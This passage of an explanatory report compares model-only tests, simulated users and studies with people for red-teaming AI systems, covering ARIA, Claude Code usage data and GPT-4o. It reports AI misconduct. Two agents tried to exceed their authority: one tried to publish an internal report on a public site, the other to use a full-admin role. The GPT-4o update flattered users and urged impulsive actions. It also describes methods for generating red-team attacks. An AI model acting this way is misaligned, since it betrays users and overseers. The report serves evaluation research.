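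The 50% figure makes the free-text "errors" look more alarming than they were. In every one, the model's main recommendation fell into the category of seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and usually it was to see one the same day. For a patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or the patient could not check them. Two language models then had to assign this advice a category letter based on its main recommendation, ignoring any conditions attached. About 60% of all free-text answers made the urgency depend on something the patient had to check or report.

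The second test shows that 51.6% is not a stable property of current models, but it doesn't rule out the problem in ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the product itself, and they used only one of the 16 versions of each case. They also can't tell whether results differed between formats because the models' advice changed or because the scoring did. In every format, the models usually gave too low an urgency rating to one case, asthma described by symptoms alone, but the doctor who audited the answers doubted that emergency care was the only defensible choice.

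Whether the conditional advice is safe depends on what the patient does with it. A patient who tests their ketones at once and finds them high will go to hospital, while one who reads only "get seen today" may wait until the evening. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend a test in which the model can ask questions and receives scripted answers. That would show whether the model asks the right questions, but finding out whether patients would follow the instructions requires a test with people.

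### The imagined user in a model-only test

Every model-only test of advice includes an imagined user, because someone has to write the user's messages. The ChatGPT Health cases gave exact durations of symptoms, and half of them also gave vital signs and laboratory results. Real patients rarely write like this. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between such prepared cases and a patient's first message the "preformulation gap", and argues that benchmarks skip the stage at which a model has to find out what is wrong.

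Testers can vary this imagined user. In the ChatGPT Health study, the chatbot's recommendation shifted in 13.3% of borderline cases when testers added a friend or relative who played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when they didn't. But testers can include only the kinds of user they think of. A simulated user writes its own messages, which appears to solve this problem if it behaves enough like a person.

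### How closely simulated users resemble people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customers' requests to a shop or an airline. Both groups worked with the same agent on the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order.

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. It completed more tasks with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It completed fewer with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' difficulty in following the task instructions. Because the error can go in either direction, a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

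Zhou and colleagues also scored how closely each simulator matched people's behaviour, results and ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

GPT-4o illustrates the differences in behaviour:

| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o as user |
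|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Trying a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated users also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, whereas people gave details gradually. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulated users were more likely to try something else politely. The researchers counted words and phrases across whole conversations, so these counts do not show how anyone reacted to a particular mistake.

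The choice of simulator can change a result by itself. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent on all 115 of the benchmark's shopping tasks. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed simulators between two versions of an agent could mistake this nearly nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

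They then compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated attempts. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of Americans on tasks where it had failed all five attempts, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three.

The first of these differences is partly a result of selection. Five failures in a row can be partly bad luck, so further simulated attempts would probably have produced some successes too. Selection doesn't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, although each level had only three tasks. The average success rates were fairly close, at about 50% in simulation, which the choice of tasks had fixed, and 45.2% with Americans. The simulation was therefore more misleading about which tasks were difficult than about overall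 success.

Simulated users were also less accurate stand-ins for some groups. Across the levels of difficulty, simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 39.4% of tasks for speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English. A developer who tested only with simulated users would have missed this disparity.

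### Which differences matter for red teaming

An unrealistic simulated user can still be adequate for some purposes. Excessive politeness may not matter much when testing whether an agent issues the correct refund, unless the agent treats rude customers differently. It matters more when testers use complaints to identify when a user notices a fault. A simulated user that works around an error without objecting leaves no clear sign that it noticed, so the measured detection rate may be too low.

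A simulated user's patience can bias the result in the other direction. Real customers sometimes give up and leave the fault uncorrected, so a simulated user that keeps trying until the agent succeeds will make the share of uncorrected faults look too small. A test of correction time should therefore include simulated users who give up early, at a rate measured with real people.

When simulated users supply complete information, testers miss a different kind of fault. If the simulated customer always gives the order number, testers won't see the agent guess which order a vague customer means. The same problem affects the analysis of failures. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. The user was the main source of 62.2% of the failures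 with people. A developer relying on simulation would concentrate on the agent's execution and might neglect its handling of unclear requests. The 62.2% figure may be somewhat too high, though, because the people were following instructions rather than pursuing their own goals.

Testing safeguards on simulated users may also give misleading results. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments, but only 46% to 63% of interactions, where an effect differs between groups or conditions. The models often produced larger effects than people did, and sometimes produced effects where the original studies had found none. A red team that tested a new warning on simulated users might therefore approve one that doesn't help real users. Simulated users would be even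 less reliable for testing whether the warning helps beginners more than experts, because that is an interaction.

Telling simulated users to behave more realistically has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling them to be less polite reduced the mismatch for some groups. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings, which made some of its behaviour more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

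People's ratings are also an imperfect standard. Of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures, participants considered 70.6% successful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the automatic check is too narrow, since it may reject a valid solution or a correct refusal. But participants may have missed faults in some of these conversations, such as a wrong database entry. Somebody would have to review the conversations to tell the two cases apart, and the missed faults would be the most useful finding for a red team.

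### When the model-only test is the better tool

Studies with people are slow, but not always expensive. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total. They needed nearly eight weeks to collect the data, and the trial appeared 16 months later, after developers had released newer models. By contrast, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) lists ten chatbots that each answered 112 prompts on a single day. Both methods need experts to write the cases and agree on the answers.

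| | Model alone | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best use | Counting the model's faults | Exploring many long conversations | Measuring what users tell the model, notice and do |
| Testing a new version | Rerun the same prompts | Rerun with the same simulator | Recruit new participants |
| Main weakness | Testers have to imagine the user | Users are too cooperative and too alike | Slow, and too small for rare faults |

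Repeatability is another advantage. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could run the same 60 cases in four formats because a model starts each conversation without remembering the last. A person who had seen a case before would answer differently the second time. But repeating a test can also repeat a mistake in it, as may have happened with the restricted prompt for ChatGPT Health.

Tests without people can also reveal rarer faults. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that follows medical flowcharts and took the right step in 99.10% of 37,200 simulated tests. That leaves about 335 errors for its developers to study. At the same error rate, the 1,800 conversations with models in the British trial would have produced about 16. Developers also need such tests for catastrophic harms, which they can't try on people.

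Some judgements also need experts instead of users. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated answers from three chatbots and found clear differences in accuracy and potential harm. Ten members of the public gave all three similar, favourable ratings. The groups were small, but the result is unsurprising because people who consult a chatbot often lack the knowledge to assess its answer. Testers should ask doctors whether medical advice is correct, and use members of the public to find out what people would do with it.

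When an agent works overnight with nobody watching, there is no user response to measure until somebody reads its report in the morning. Until then, safety depends on the agent's own behaviour and on automatic checks.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers compare many agents with simulated users, then ask people to complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and difficult ones. They also suggest reporting whether the agents rank in the same order with people as in the simulation. If the order changes, the simulated results can't support a claim about which agent works better for real users.

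## Exercises that combine red teamers and ordinary users

Attacks, fixed prompts and ordinary use are easier to compare when one organisation runs all three on the same systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did this in the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Five organisations submitted seven text chatbots. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues published the results in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* in November 2025.

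In the pilot described in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), each application went through three levels of testing. In model testing, NIST sent the application a fixed set of prompts to check whether it did what its developer claimed. In red teaming, people tried to break its safeguards to find out how often and under what conditions those safeguards failed. In field testing, people used it for ordinary purposes so that NIST could learn what ordinary users came across, how they perceived it and what they intended to do next.

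### Harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks

Testers did not look for dangerous information. They worked on three everyday tasks, each of which stood in for a more serious risk.

| Task | What the application should do | Risk it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing anything after a chosen episode | Releasing private or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that fits the user's diet | Serving some groups of people worse than others |
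| Pathfinder | Give factual travel advice | Stating false information with confidence |

This avoids part of the ethical problem with harms that testers can't expose people to, since a spoiled ending injures nobody. But the substitute represents the application's behaviour better than the user's, because a viewer has a reason to object to a spoiler, while somebody who asked for a weapon recipe has no such reason to object to getting it. The meal planner is more realistic, because a person with a nut allergy has the same reason to reject a recipe with nuts in a test as at home.

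An application could break a task's rules either by releasing prohibited information or by withholding permitted information. A chatbot that avoided spoilers by refusing to discuss the series at all would therefore fail.

The three levels tested the meal planner in very different ways. The eight fixed prompts all concerned hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a nut allergy, coeliac disease or a budget of $50. Red teamers tried to make the planner suggest forbidden ingredients or withhold food information a user had asked for. Field testers planned a meal around their own diets and preferences, and chatted until they felt they had what they needed.

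### What testers and annotators recorded

After each task, field testers filled in a questionnaire, which NIST (2025) printed in full with the other testing materials. They rated the information from 1 to 7 on six scales, including how helpful, accurate and complete it was. They used a four-point scale to say how much they agreed that, depending on the task, the application had revealed spoilers, ignored their diet or given false travel information. They used the same scale to say whether they trusted the application and could rely on it. Finally, they said how likely they were to watch the show, cook the meal or take the trip.

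Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort this took. They also said whether it was obvious when the application had broken the rules. Because they were looking for violations, their answers are weak evidence of what an unsuspecting user would notice.

Seven annotators then read the conversations and made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues. Of these annotations, 964 concerned risk. The annotators recorded a violation in 185 of them and no violation in 445, and could not decide in 111. They were not asked the question in the other 223 because of how they had answered an earlier one. When they were asked, they were undecided 15% of the time, even with the whole transcript to read. A user in the middle of a task may find it harder to decide, although users know some things that annotators don't, such as which episodes they have already seen.

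### How the answers become one score

Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough to describe an AI system's performance. NIST's scoring method still ends in a single number, but keeps the figures behind it visible. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, call this method a measurement tree, with individual answers at the bottom and each step up combining several results into one. All scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk that the application is not valid and reliable, or roughly, that it doesn't do its job dependably.

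The TV-spoiler application's scores combine as follows:

| Level of testing | Annotators | Testers | Score for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 2.29 | – | 2.29 |
| Red teaming | 3.75 | 3.34 | 3.55 |
| Field testing | 3.58 | 5.00 | 4.29 |

The score for a level is the average of the annotators' and testers' scores, so field testing gets (3.58 + 5.00) ÷ 2 = 4.29. The overall score is the highest of the three level scores, which is also 4.29.

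Taking the highest level is cautious, because a good result in one kind of test can't cancel a bad result in another. But the outcome depends heavily on whether the scores below that level are combined by median or mean. The field testers' 5.00 is the median of five scores, which were 5.00 each for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, 1.67 for accuracy and 0.0 for spoilers. The mean of those scores is 3.33. If NIST had used the mean, as it did for the annotators, field testing would have scored 3.46, and the overall score would have been red teaming's 3.55.

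The five scores also show what kind of risk the 4.29 represents. Field testers were lukewarm about how helpful and complete the answers were, but their median score for spoilers was zero. Annotators gave the same level of testing a score of 3.26 for rule violations. Testers may have overlooked some spoilers, especially if they didn't know the series well. Or the application may have withheld permitted information, which annotators counted as a violation but the question about spoilers did not cover. A median of zero can also hide a minority of testers who did see a spoiler. These explanations have very different implications for safety, and the scores don't show which apply.

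### Why the three levels disagree

Greenberg and colleagues present trees for three of the applications, and each one did worst at a different level.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Only scores in the same row can fairly be compared. NIST warns that comparing the applications with each other is "not meaningful", because they were different products doing different tasks. The scores also have no measure of uncertainty. The pilot's rules barred participating organisations from advertising it or making claims about performance.

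The meal planner's results are the most puzzling because it looked much riskier with fixed prompts (6.30) than in field testing (2.80). Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons: users missed problems that annotators spotted, the application handled isolated automated prompts poorly, or the prompts did not resemble real use.

Missed problems can't explain most of the gap. Annotators also scored the field testers' conversations, at 3.56. The drop from 6.30 to 3.56 is therefore a difference between annotators' scores for two sets of conversations, and only the drop from 3.56 to 2.80 comes from averaging in the users' more favourable ratings. The prompts are a likelier cause. There were only eight, all about the same barbecue, and one asked for the food "the more raw, the better". Some began with phrases such as "Actually, this is what I meant", which would make little sense if the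 application had not received the previous message. Greenberg and colleagues also point out that the high scores came from small samples.

A developer who saw only the model-only result would have thought the meal planner had serious problems, while one who saw only the field test would have thought it was fairly safe. Either could have been wrong. Field testers used their own diets, so if few of them had an allergy, the field test would barely have tested for the most dangerous mistake. Fixed prompts can guarantee that an allergy comes up.

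The way the tree combines the results also makes the users' reactions less informative than they could be. When annotators see a fault and users don't, the users' good ratings lower the overall risk score. It should rise instead, because under the harm formula a fault is more dangerous when users miss it. NIST publishes both figures, so readers can see the gap themselves. Users' ratings may also have no effect on the overall score. For example, the meal planner's field testers could have given it any risk score up to 9.04 without changing its overall score of 6.30.

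Some of the annotators' scores should also be read with caution. For superfluous information in field testing, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42. Three chatbots doing different tasks are unlikely to give almost exactly the same amount of superfluous information, so this item may reflect the scoring more than the applications. Its category had only 65 annotations, made by two people.

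### Trust ratings with nothing to compare them to

The published questionnaires don't measure calibration or correction time. NIST asked field testers whether they trusted the application in general, but not whether they trusted a particular answer, and it did not ask when they had noticed a mistake or what they had done about it. The published scores also exclude the answers about trust and reliance.

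NIST collected much of the data it would need for further analysis. Each field-testing session could have both a questionnaire and annotations, so an analyst could roughly estimate the trust miscalibration gap by comparing average trust in sessions with and without a violation. The question about cooking the meal is even more useful. If annotators found a forbidden ingredient in the recipe and the tester still reported being "very likely" to cook it, the tester had accepted the fault, at least in intention. Counting such cases would give an approximate acceptance rate. An analyst could also use the transcripts to count the messages between a mistake and the user's objection.

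The plan relied on testers' own reports of what they would do, and the manipulation experiments found that people's stated views can change much more than their behaviour. The small number of testers is a bigger problem. Greenberg and colleagues count 51 red teamers but only 19 field testers. Even if none of the 19 had been harmed, the true rate of harm could still have been about 15%. The plan also called for comparing demographic groups, and 19 people are far too few for that.

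In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, a guide to planning an ARIA-style evaluation of an AI application, which outlines the components of one. In its pilot, which covered seven applications, NIST decided which questions would count towards the score only after testing had finished, a weakness that better planning would address. In the pilot report, NIST proposed making this decision at the design stage, aligning the questions for annotators and testers, and developing ways to show uncertainty. An organisation that wants to measure calibration or correction time also has to plan for it at the design stage.

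### How instructions change what red teamers find

A red-teaming score depends partly on what the organisers told the red teamers to do. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them carried out by people and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some organisers invited people to provoke any bad behaviour, while others named one risk and defined its subcategories. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks.

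They then tested how much the wording of the instructions matters. They took the instructions from five real exercises with human red teamers, including ones run by Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, and rewrote them for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to a person's autonomy), each at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed added instructions for making a particular poison. This gave 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 sets of instructions. A language model wrote 100 attacks from each set and launched them against five other models, making 22,500 attacks in total.

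Attacks succeeded more often when the harm was described in the least or the most detail than when the level of detail was in between. They also succeeded more often with short or long instructions than with medium-length ones. Success was more common when the instructions included examples and less common when they explicitly defined the harm. Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns when they used a more advanced model as both attacker and target.

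The results for level of detail are the most reliable, because the researchers deliberately varied it within each set of instructions. Length, examples and definitions mostly varied between the five original texts. With so few texts, which also differed in other ways, it is hard to isolate the effect of any one feature. The attackers were language models, which are known to be sensitive to small changes in wording. People might respond less strongly or differently.

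Still, the study is a good reason to publish instructions along with results, as NIST did. ARIA's red teamers were given a definition of success and examples, such as getting the travel application to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu. If people react as the models did, the definition and the examples would have opposite effects on the success rate. Nobody can tell from the pilot how much its red-teaming scores would have changed with other wording.

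Instructions matter in field testing too. NIST asked participants to find out about a TV series without getting spoilers, and later asked them whether they had seen any. The participants knew from the start which fault to look for, and anyone who had completed one questionnaire could guess what the next would ask. They would therefore probably notice a larger share of spoilers than ordinary users would.

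### Red teamers who belong to the group at risk

The choice of participants can matter as much as their instructions. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans see people from these universities as less capable than graduates of prestigious universities in Seoul, a prejudice that can affect hiring, friendships and marriage. The participants tried to make language models produce stereotypes about people like themselves.

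The reason to recruit them is that this prejudice often looks like a fair judgement of merit, so outsiders may not recognise it in a chatbot's answer. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which members of a targeted group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. This is a problem for any exercise that uses only a few annotators, because the amount of harm they find may depend on who they are.

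Participants used their experience of discrimination to work out where a model might be biased and how to expose that bias. The work caused stress and led some to think more negatively about their own group, but it also gave participants a sense of agency because they saw themselves as protecting others from harmful AI.

To protect participants, the researchers warned of offensive content in the advertisement and had applicants complete a questionnaire about symptoms of trauma. Of the 117 people who expressed interest, seven reported symptoms such as disturbed sleep or emotional numbness. The researchers excluded them and gave them information about counselling. Participants received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, and filled in questionnaires on mood, self-esteem and awareness of stigma before and after it.

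The screening was right, but it excluded the people most likely to be hurt by the work, so an exercise without screening could do more harm than this one did. The study measured 20 people before and after one session, so it can't show whether the stress or the sense of agency lasted, or how much of the stress came from the offensive content rather than from two hours of demanding work.

These red teamers were both attackers and affected users, so their reactions are evidence about the harm as well as a downside of the test. Those reactions don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter such a stereotype or how encountering one unprepared would feel. The participants had gone looking for it, which may have softened the effect, but they also saw many more examples than a user normally would.

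### Red teams without user research

Most red teams don't include the people at risk, and some know little about them. *Organization Matters*, which draws on 17 interviews with people involved in red teaming in China, found a lack of user-centred methods. Subtle risks to vulnerable users often became visible only after a product's release. The paper links this to resistance and inertia inside organisations, and also found that vulnerable red teamers were marginalised.

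The interviewees were aged 20 to 35, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. The researchers recruited them through professional and social networks, then through referrals from other interviewees, so they may not be typical of red teamers even in China. But their backgrounds help to explain the problem, because a team with nobody over 35 can write prompts as a confused pensioner might, but has to guess how the pensioner would react to the answer.

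The researchers recommend adding user research to red teaming and red teaming throughout development, not only before release. But early versions of a product change quickly, so large studies of them would soon be out of date. Small field tests are a reasonable compromise at that stage, since a handful of users can be enough to reveal a risk the team had not imagined.

### What the EU's code asks for

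European rules give developers some reason to study people, but do not specifically require it. In July 2025, working groups led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues completed the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires developers to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations for each risk they identify. Suitable methods include human uplift studies, benchmarks and red teaming. Developers can also gather information about a risk by interviewing experts and members of the public.

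The code therefore accepts studies with human participants as a method but does not separately require them. Where such studies had become the normal way to evaluate a risk, the code's demand for state-of-the-art evaluations could make them hard to avoid. Otherwise, a developer could argue that benchmarks and red teaming were enough.

Uplift studies also differ from field tests in what they measure. A typical one tests whether people can complete a dangerous task better with AI than without it, so the danger comes from the model's correct answers, whereas a study of over-reliance looks for harm from its wrong ones. Guidance on uplift is still developing, and on 24 November 2026 NIST asked for public comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. A developer who runs an uplift study already has participants, tasks and a record of their conversations, so recording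 which of the model's wrong answers the participants followed would take little extra work.

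## Evidence from usage records, incidents and surveys

Records of people using AI for their own work can supply the real stakes, millions of sessions and months of practice that most experiments lack. These people have real files to lose, and no researcher chose their tasks. Reading such records isn't red teaming in itself, because nobody sets out to make the system fail. But red teamers can learn from them which faults users let through and when users check least, and use this to decide where to plant the next fault.

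Usage logs don't show the faults that users overlooked, so testers can't calculate a detection rate from the logs unless somebody goes back and finds those faults.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with agents, including sessions of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, in which the agent acts without asking permission, in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

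Anthropic interprets these figures as a change of strategy as users gain experience. New users check each action beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users are better at judging when to trust the agent. Figures from Anthropic's staff fit this account. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Improvements in the models and the product could also explain these changes.

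The same figures could also be consistent with users becoming less vigilant. A user who approves every action by hand can object by refusing a prompt, but the interruption rate doesn't include refusals. Suppose a new user sees three prompts in a turn and refuses each one 3% of the time, the average rate among Claude Code users in August 2026. That user would refuse at least one prompt in about 9% of turns (1 − 0.97³), in addition to interrupting in 5%. A user who auto-approves everything and interrupts in 9% of turns would object less often than the new user. Three prompts per turn is an assumption, but the example shows how the interruption rate could rise while users check less overall.

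The experienced users may instead be different people doing different work. Anthropic counted only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged almost five a day. That group excludes people who tried the agent and gave up early. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that manual approval is the default setting, so some of the change may only reflect people adjusting the product to their preferences.

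Users' expertise seems to matter when a session runs into trouble. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to rate how much each user knew about the task in about 400,000 sessions. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of novices' sessions. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. If novices who give up also stop using the product, the remaining users will be more skilled on average even if nobody learns anything. However, the expertise rating isn't independent of the outcome, because the model based it partly on whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way round.

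Interruptions are a rough measure of detection. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. These percentages combine all users, so they don't show whether experienced users' extra interruptions were corrections.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7% by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure, so counting only interruptions would have missed about nine tenths of the objections.

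The dataset also includes the code that developers finally saved to their projects, so researchers can look for faults that users missed. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote virtually all of the saved code, and 55.9% in sessions where both the person and the agent wrote code. Baumann and colleagues point out that keeping more could mean either that the agent did better work or that users looked less closely. An automatic scan found about 3.2 times as many new security weaknesses per line in the agent-written code as in the jointly written code. This makes less scrutiny the more plausible explanation, although the projects may have differed and such scans can raise false alarms. A red team that wants to plant a security weakness should probably start with sessions where the agent writes nearly all the code.

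### Approving commands and rejecting plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex.

The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users approve carelessly. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of prompts. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of careless approval, because those testers saw a command that nobody should have approved. Similarly, a user who rejects a plan hasn't necessarily found a fault in it and may just prefer another approach.

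Still, the contrast fits the way people divide work with an agent. In the study of 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of those about how to do it. Testers could put the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others, then compare how many people object. If many more people objected to the step in the plan, developers would have a reason to include risky steps there.

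The approval rate also leaves out actions that users have exempted from review. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules exempt far more than they appear to. For example, a rule that permits any Python command lets the agent do almost anything, because it can put any instruction into a Python script. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

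People also seem to check less when the work is complex. In Anthropic's February study, which included other companies' agents built on Claude, humans were involved in some way in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Output that looks finished may have a similar effect. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 chatbot conversations from one week in January. When Claude produced something like a document, an app or code, users gave more detailed instructions but were less likely to notice missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7) or question its reasoning (3.1). The differences are small, and some users may have run the code or shown the draft to a colleague, which a chat log doesn't record.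 Researchers could observe those outside checks too in an experiment, by planting an error in a polished document.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode, its automated check, in real use. The comparison covered sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had opted in to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

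These are shares of flagged sessions only. Across all sessions, serious harm would be more common in auto mode if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. For example, if people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode and the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions, about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Anthropic did not publish the two flagging rates with the comparison. Auto mode sessions may well contain more to flag, because auto mode lets an agent work for longer without stopping.

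Auto mode was still optional, so users had also chosen their own mode. Somebody about to change a live database may prefer to approve each step, which would put more of the dangerous work in the manual group. The auto group could equally have more of it, if people who leave an agent alone for hours give it riskier jobs. It also isn't clear how the model scored cases where a user knowingly approved a risky deletion without having asked for it.

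The experiment with testers avoids these selection problems but had no real stakes. Anthropic's change of default on 14 August moved many people into auto mode who had not chosen it, so their usage could be studied with real stakes and less selection. Anthropic could compare the change in their harm rate with the change among Enterprise customers, for whom auto mode stayed optional at first.

Incidents give red teams realistic faults to copy. At Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing, tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode stopped both, so nobody knows whether a person would have stopped them. Testers could find out by asking people whether they would approve the same two actions.

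### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

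A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the evidence the company had before the launch. Its offline tests, run on the model alone, generally looked good, but no test in the release process specifically tracked sycophancy. In a small A/B test, OpenAI gave some users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who chat freely with each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly name sycophancy. OpenAI launched the new version because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

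The update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test then relied partly on the same kind of rating to evaluate the updated model. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on such a test, so the test was a poor independent check.

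OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. This was quick for a product of that size, but it did not help users who had already acted on the new model's encouragement.

The incident gives mixed support for testing with people. Ordinary users gave the wrong signal. Only experts gave a warning, and OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than the numbers. A model-only test might also have caught the problem before launch, for example with prompts in which somebody describes a reckless plan and asks for support. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not made such a test part of its release process.

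Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to the process. It committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give expert impressions more weight, to announce even small updates and their known limitations, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before release. Early access will help only if OpenAI asks the volunteers about more than whether they like the model.

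### Conversations that may weaken users' judgement

Users also gave high ratings to troubling conversations in a much larger set of records. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

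The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The table combines those results with the rates of severe cases from Anthropic's summary of the study. The last two columns compare the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations.

| What the conversation may distort | Example | Severe cases | Ratings where the risk was moderate or severe | Ratings where distortion seemed to have occurred |
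|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's theory of a plot against them | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
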